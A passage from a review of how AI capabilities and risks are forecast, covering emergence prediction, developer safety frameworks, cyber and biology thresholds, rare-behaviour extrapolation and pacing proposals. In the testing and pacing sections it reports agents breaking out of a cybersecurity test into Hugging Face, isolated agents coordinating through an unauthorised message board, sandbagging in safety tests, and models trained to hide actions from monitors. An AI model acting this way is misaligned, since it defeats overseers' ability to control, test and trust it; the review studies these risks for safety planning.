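The methods above all need models that show some sign of the ability, either in their scores or in the probabilities they give to correct answers. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues started from models that still scored no better than chance. They had noticed that a little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that training on more examples extends this to even weaker ones.

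They describe an ability's appearance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is a model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E to a higher loss, following the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model during pretraining, fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples, and fitted the curve's constants. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning. They checked this forecast against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

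All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats, but they gave only a short lead. When the researchers withheld the later versions of the small model, they could still forecast the ability ahead of models trained with more compute: 4.3 times as much for the MMLU exam, 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for a grammar test and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. A developer whose training runs grow fourfold each year would get about a year's warning in the best case and under six months in the worst. Snell and colleagues say that this is far short of the thousandfold lead in the GPT-4 report, although OpenAI was forecasting an ability that had already begun to appear.

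The tests also favoured the method in two ways. The researchers chose tasks on which larger models had already improved, so the study doesn't measure how often the method predicts an improvement that never happens. They compared different formulas for E(D) on these same four tasks, so although the result was checked on held-out data, they still had some freedom to choose a formula that suited those tasks.

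They made one forecast about an ability that no model in the series had. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Their method predicted emergence at a loss about 0.15 nats lower, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody has checked the forecast. The conversion also shows that a margin of 0.1 nats is generous, since it would correspond to a two- to threefold difference in size for models like these.

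Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change already under way in the model, or it may bring out an ability the model has but does not show when prompted. They warn that the method may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method, or to agents that must combine many skills.

### Language models that forecast training runs

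*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts accuracy without an explicit formula. Trained on the records of publicly available models, the network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

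Language models can make similar forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. They showed 11 language models the first 20% of each run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. A forecast scores 0 if it is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 if it is perfect.

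| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, measured by loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly measured by reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public, often with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models' extra information gave them little advantage on smooth loss curves. It helped more with noisy rewards, where removing the description and code lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.43 to 0.33. None of the methods was good at spotting runs that would fail. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures in advance, and it tracked the same measure that defined many of them.

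Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. In half of them, they stopped updating the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) after the first 20% of training, so the early curve could not reveal the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

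The 36 pairs are limited evidence that the models know how training works, because they all tested the same change with different learning rates, schedules and random seeds. The models judged one intervention well, and it was a fairly ordinary one that they may have read about. Other results suggest that the forecasts depend heavily on examples. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in forecasting loss curves by 39%, and a model with only 2 billion parameters matched Claude Opus 5 on the same task after training on fewer than a thousand past runs.

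Zhao and colleagues point out that recall cannot help with an untried design, so a good forecast would have to come from understanding the mechanism. Testing this would require many unfamiliar changes, some helpful and some harmful. Even if a language model passed, people would have a reliable forecaster but no explanation they could examine. These forecasts also start too late to warn about new abilities, after a fifth of the training run, and they predict losses and rewards rather than what the finished model can do.

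### What the explanations of emergence contributed

Biderman and colleagues compare forecasting in AI with predicting the path of a thrown ball. The equations for the ball follow from a deeper theory of forces, not just from curves fitted to earlier throws. No forecast of a large model's abilities has had such a theory behind it, although some explanations helped researchers decide what to measure.

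The scoring view helped most. It gives a reason to track the logarithm of the pass rate and to expect it to follow a power law, and it explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. However, OpenAI published its HumanEval forecasts in March 2023, shortly before the Stanford researchers set out their version of the argument, so that success cannot be credited to their theory. Hu and colleagues more plausibly used the idea when they later forecast a programming score from small models' rare successes.

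The compression view fits the practice of forecasting through loss. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well even after fine-tuning, which let them use one small model in place of several larger ones. But researchers adopted loss because it had correlated with scores in earlier studies, and the compression view does not specify the loss at which any ability will appear. Lourie and colleagues reported in 2026 that loss corresponds to ability only while the training data stay the same. When developers change the data, small experiments are much less useful for predicting what a large model will do.

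The skill-unit view could explain the pattern Ruan and colleagues found. If every model learned skills in order of frequency, the number of skills it had learned would determine all its scores. One measure did account for nearly 80% of the variation, and model families trained on unusual mixtures of text could account for the rest. But the compression view leads to much the same expectation, and Ruan and colleagues used neither view to build their formula. Nobody has forecast a large model's abilities by counting how often its training text calls for each skill.

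The world-model and circuit views have not contributed to any of these forecasts. The circuit view might help explain why fine-tuning reveals abilities early. If fine-tuning completes a circuit that pretraining has partly built, researchers should find the unfinished circuit in models that respond to a few hundred examples, but not in models that don't. They could then look for such circuits in a small model to predict which abilities fine-tuning would bring out.

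## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Forecasts matter most for abilities that could cause severe harm, because safeguards take time to build. If a developer discovers such an ability only by testing a trained model, the model already has it. Thieves could copy the model's parameters, and even the test can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an investigation the following month.

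### What the thresholds require

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High level could make existing dangers considerably worse, so OpenAI needs safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for the Critical level, and its rule was to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it did.

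A test just before release is early enough for the High level but too late for the Critical level, for which OpenAI needs either a forecast or tests during training.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied even more on advance notice. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

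### Test intervals, margins and forecasts

Developers used to schedule tests by computing power. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods. Staff also had to forecast informally whether further training would improve the results before the next round. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

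Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Each report must include test results, safeguards and plans for further monitoring, but it need not forecast what the next model will do. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

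One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on a forecast. Anthropic would treat AI research as dangerously automated if progress reached double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause. If models normally gained a factor of 9 in effective compute each year, double that rate would be a factor of 81 each year. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, close to the twofold threshold, so a small change in the assumed baseline could change whether Anthropic has crossed it.

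Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds forecasting into its tests. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous capability level to flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. The framework does not give the size of the buffer or a method for calculating it.

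The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most explicit request for forecasts. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that divide a serious risk into tiers must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They also need a safety margin that allows for later improvements, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

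These estimates could become registered forecasts of dangerous abilities, and such forecasts are very rare. But signatories do not have to publish their frameworks in full, so outsiders may be unable to score the forecasts. Each company also judges when its own model has entered a new tier, which gives it some control over whether its forecast comes true.

### Cybersecurity

In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. It expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. Two months later, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

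OpenAI's warning was useful, but it is weak evidence that anyone could forecast the ability. OpenAI gave no date or probability. It applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The model was also the first that OpenAI had directly trained to find software flaws, so the company had some control over the result.

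*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that the model was not explicitly trained to exploit software flaws, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In one experiment, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last long. Anthropic correctly predicted the direction of the change, but did not say how large it would be or when it would come.

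The argument about long answers is one possible explanation for the jump. Suppose an exploit takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 36%. The explanation is an accommodation, because nobody published the success rate for each step beforehand. But it suggests that testers could get earlier warning by recording how far each failed attempt progressed, since a tester who counted only finished exploits would have seen almost none from Opus 4.6.

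OpenAI had little time to prepare for the next threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. The announcement describes advances in coding and cybersecurity together, without indicating how much came from training aimed at security, and it mentions no earlier forecast of Astra's level.

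OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was moving work into more isolated computing environments and had extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

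OpenAI found the ability through testing before it released the model. But the Critical level is supposed to trigger safeguards during development, and OpenAI was still building many of them when it found that Astra might have reached that level. A forecast several months earlier, even of only a one-in-three chance, could have let the company finish them first.

### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

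Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

The doubt is reasonable, because nobody can safely test the higher threshold by having a team develop a new weapon. Testers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or parts of a harmless project. A model could improve steadily on all of these while lacking one ability that the full task needs, then gain it between two rounds of testing. It could also do well on every substitute and still be of little practical use.

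Hong and colleagues found a gap of this second kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Language models were already scoring well on biology benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

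The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A safety framework would need to distinguish between the two ends of that range.

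Trials like this measure practical help to people without much training, which is the concern of the lower threshold. They are slow, however. The experiment ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. Because the participants were novices, the results also provide little evidence about whether a model could replace a leading specialist on an expert team.

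### Forecasting rare behaviour without a theory of learning

A developer may also want to know how a finished model will behave when millions of people use it. A harmful response that never appears in a test of a thousand queries may still appear among a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) shows how to estimate this risk from a small test.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" first measures how likely a model is to produce a harmful behaviour in response to each query. For a specific piece of text, it calculates this from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so it can measure a one-in-a-billion chance without waiting for the text to appear. It then uses extreme-value theory to extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to a much larger set of queries. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst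 flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Each probability p becomes a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ should fall in roughly a straight line as ψ rises. Researchers can fit the line to the top few queries in a test and extend it. In this example, with invented numbers, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others from the line:

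| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance that such a query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1.7% |

The test would almost certainly have shown no harmful responses, but the riskiest of a million user queries would produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time.

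Jones and colleagues used the method to forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts did not require an account of how the model had learned these behaviours, which is good evidence that people can forecast some risks without a theory of emergence.

The method extrapolates from a few queries to many on the same model, so it does not predict what new abilities a larger model will have. It also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send, but an attacker would search for the queries most likely to produce harmful output. If a model lacks the knowledge to design a weapon, no number of queries will elicit a design, so the fitted line would overstate the risk.

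### Whether frequent testing can replace forecasts

Perhaps developers do not need to understand why abilities appear if they test often and leave a wide safety margin. This approach works whichever explanation of emergence is correct. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its early-warning tests often enough to alert it before a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Engineers use similar margins for materials whose failure they can't predict exactly.

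The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve, how often developers test, and how long safeguards take to build. For steady progress it is

margin = r · (T + B) + g

where r is the rate of improvement, T is the time between tests, B is the time needed to build safeguards, and g is the amount by which tests underestimate the model. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, tests take place every four months, safeguards take eight months to build, and better prompting or tools could add 5 points. The alert then has to be 20 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles, it has to be 35 points below.

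Testing more often reduces only T. Even with continuous testing, the margin in this example would be 15 points, because safeguards would still take eight months to build. A wide margin would also force the developer to restrict or monitor many harmless models. At 15 points a year, a margin of 20 points would trigger an alert about 16 months before a model became dangerous. People under commercial pressure may start to ignore such alerts.

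Post-training can use up a margin without a new pretraining run. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's index is larger than the margin in the example. Google partly addresses this by checking for changes in capability after post-training, but these checks do not help with improvements that others make after release. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies.

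Rapid progress causes problems for the tests as well as the margin. The full title of METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". When a model solves nearly every problem in a test, the score can no longer show how close the model is to the next threshold. Harder tests take time to build, and trials with human participants take longer still. A further problem, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging, is that a model may perform worse in a safety test than it would in real use. If OpenAI cannot overcome this, it plans to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do.

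The approach is weakest for abilities that nobody has thought to test, because a margin can be set only on a scale that measures the ability. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can measure the relevant abilities. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Coordination among agents is not one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. The EU code lists open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, among the methods that signatories can use. Such testing makes it more likely that an unforeseen ability will be discovered, but only once a model has it.

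Frequent testing therefore works well for abilities that people can measure, that grow fairly steadily, and for which safeguards are quick to build. For other abilities, a developer has to forecast how far a model could improve before the next test. This forecast can be much less precise than a prediction of when an ability will appear, because an upper limit on the size of a jump would be enough. But the evidence for that limit has to come from past jumps or from a theory of what causes them. The Firefox results show how quickly a limit based on recent models could fail.

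Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying a finished model to an autopsy and argues that watching circuits form during training could let developers intervene before a dangerous ability appears. Howe's alarms did warn of induction heads in small models, but nobody knows which part forms first for the abilities in the safety frameworks, so watching circuits cannot yet replace a margin.

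### Proposals to pace development

In late 2026, developers began to propose limits on how fast the most capable models advance. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers required to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI favours log-perplexity as the measure and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that the proposal amounts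 to having no limits.

Setting a loss limit to keep models below a dangerous level of ability requires knowing which loss corresponds to that level. It is doubtful that people know this, because loss is only weakly linked to particular abilities. For example, if developers stop at the lowest loss at which they can still monitor their models, reinforcement learning could then make those models better at hiding what they do, and monitoring could fail without any change in loss. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but says a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

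*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simpler rule, that developers should not train models with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss is detached from evaluations people can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues reply that these problems only affect the decision about when to slow down, and they think the case for slowing down now is already clear. The rule assumes that a lower loss generally makes models more capable, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which abilities appear at which loss.

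They still expect such a cap to be incomplete. Post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, and that AI could then find ways to build smarter systems without lowering the loss. Developers would also keep discovering better training methods that they could not use under the cap. If the cap ended, or a company broke it, those methods could all come into use at once.

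This stored progress would make forecasting harder. If methods kept improving at the rate at which OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, a six-month cap would store up a loss reduction of about 0.08, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first model after the cap could then improve by far more than a margin based on normal progress would allow. Lifting the cap in small steps and testing at each one would reduce the danger. Larsen and colleagues also propose limiting research into better pretraining methods and having a third party judge compliance. Despite their objections, they think even the simple cap would do more good than harm.

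Other measures track how AI is developed instead of the models themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so they can monitor these figures.

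The first measure could give early warning if automated research is what speeds up progress. It would not show whether the next model will be better at hacking or at designing a virus, and a large gain could still come from a single human idea. The share of computing power going to training is easier to audit than loss or ability, but more efficient methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing power. The figures on oversight depend least on assumptions about future abilities, since they concern whether people could notice and stop an agent that did something unexpected. But oversight that works on today's agents may fail on more capable ones, and a developer would need some idea of what those agents will be able to do to prepare for them.
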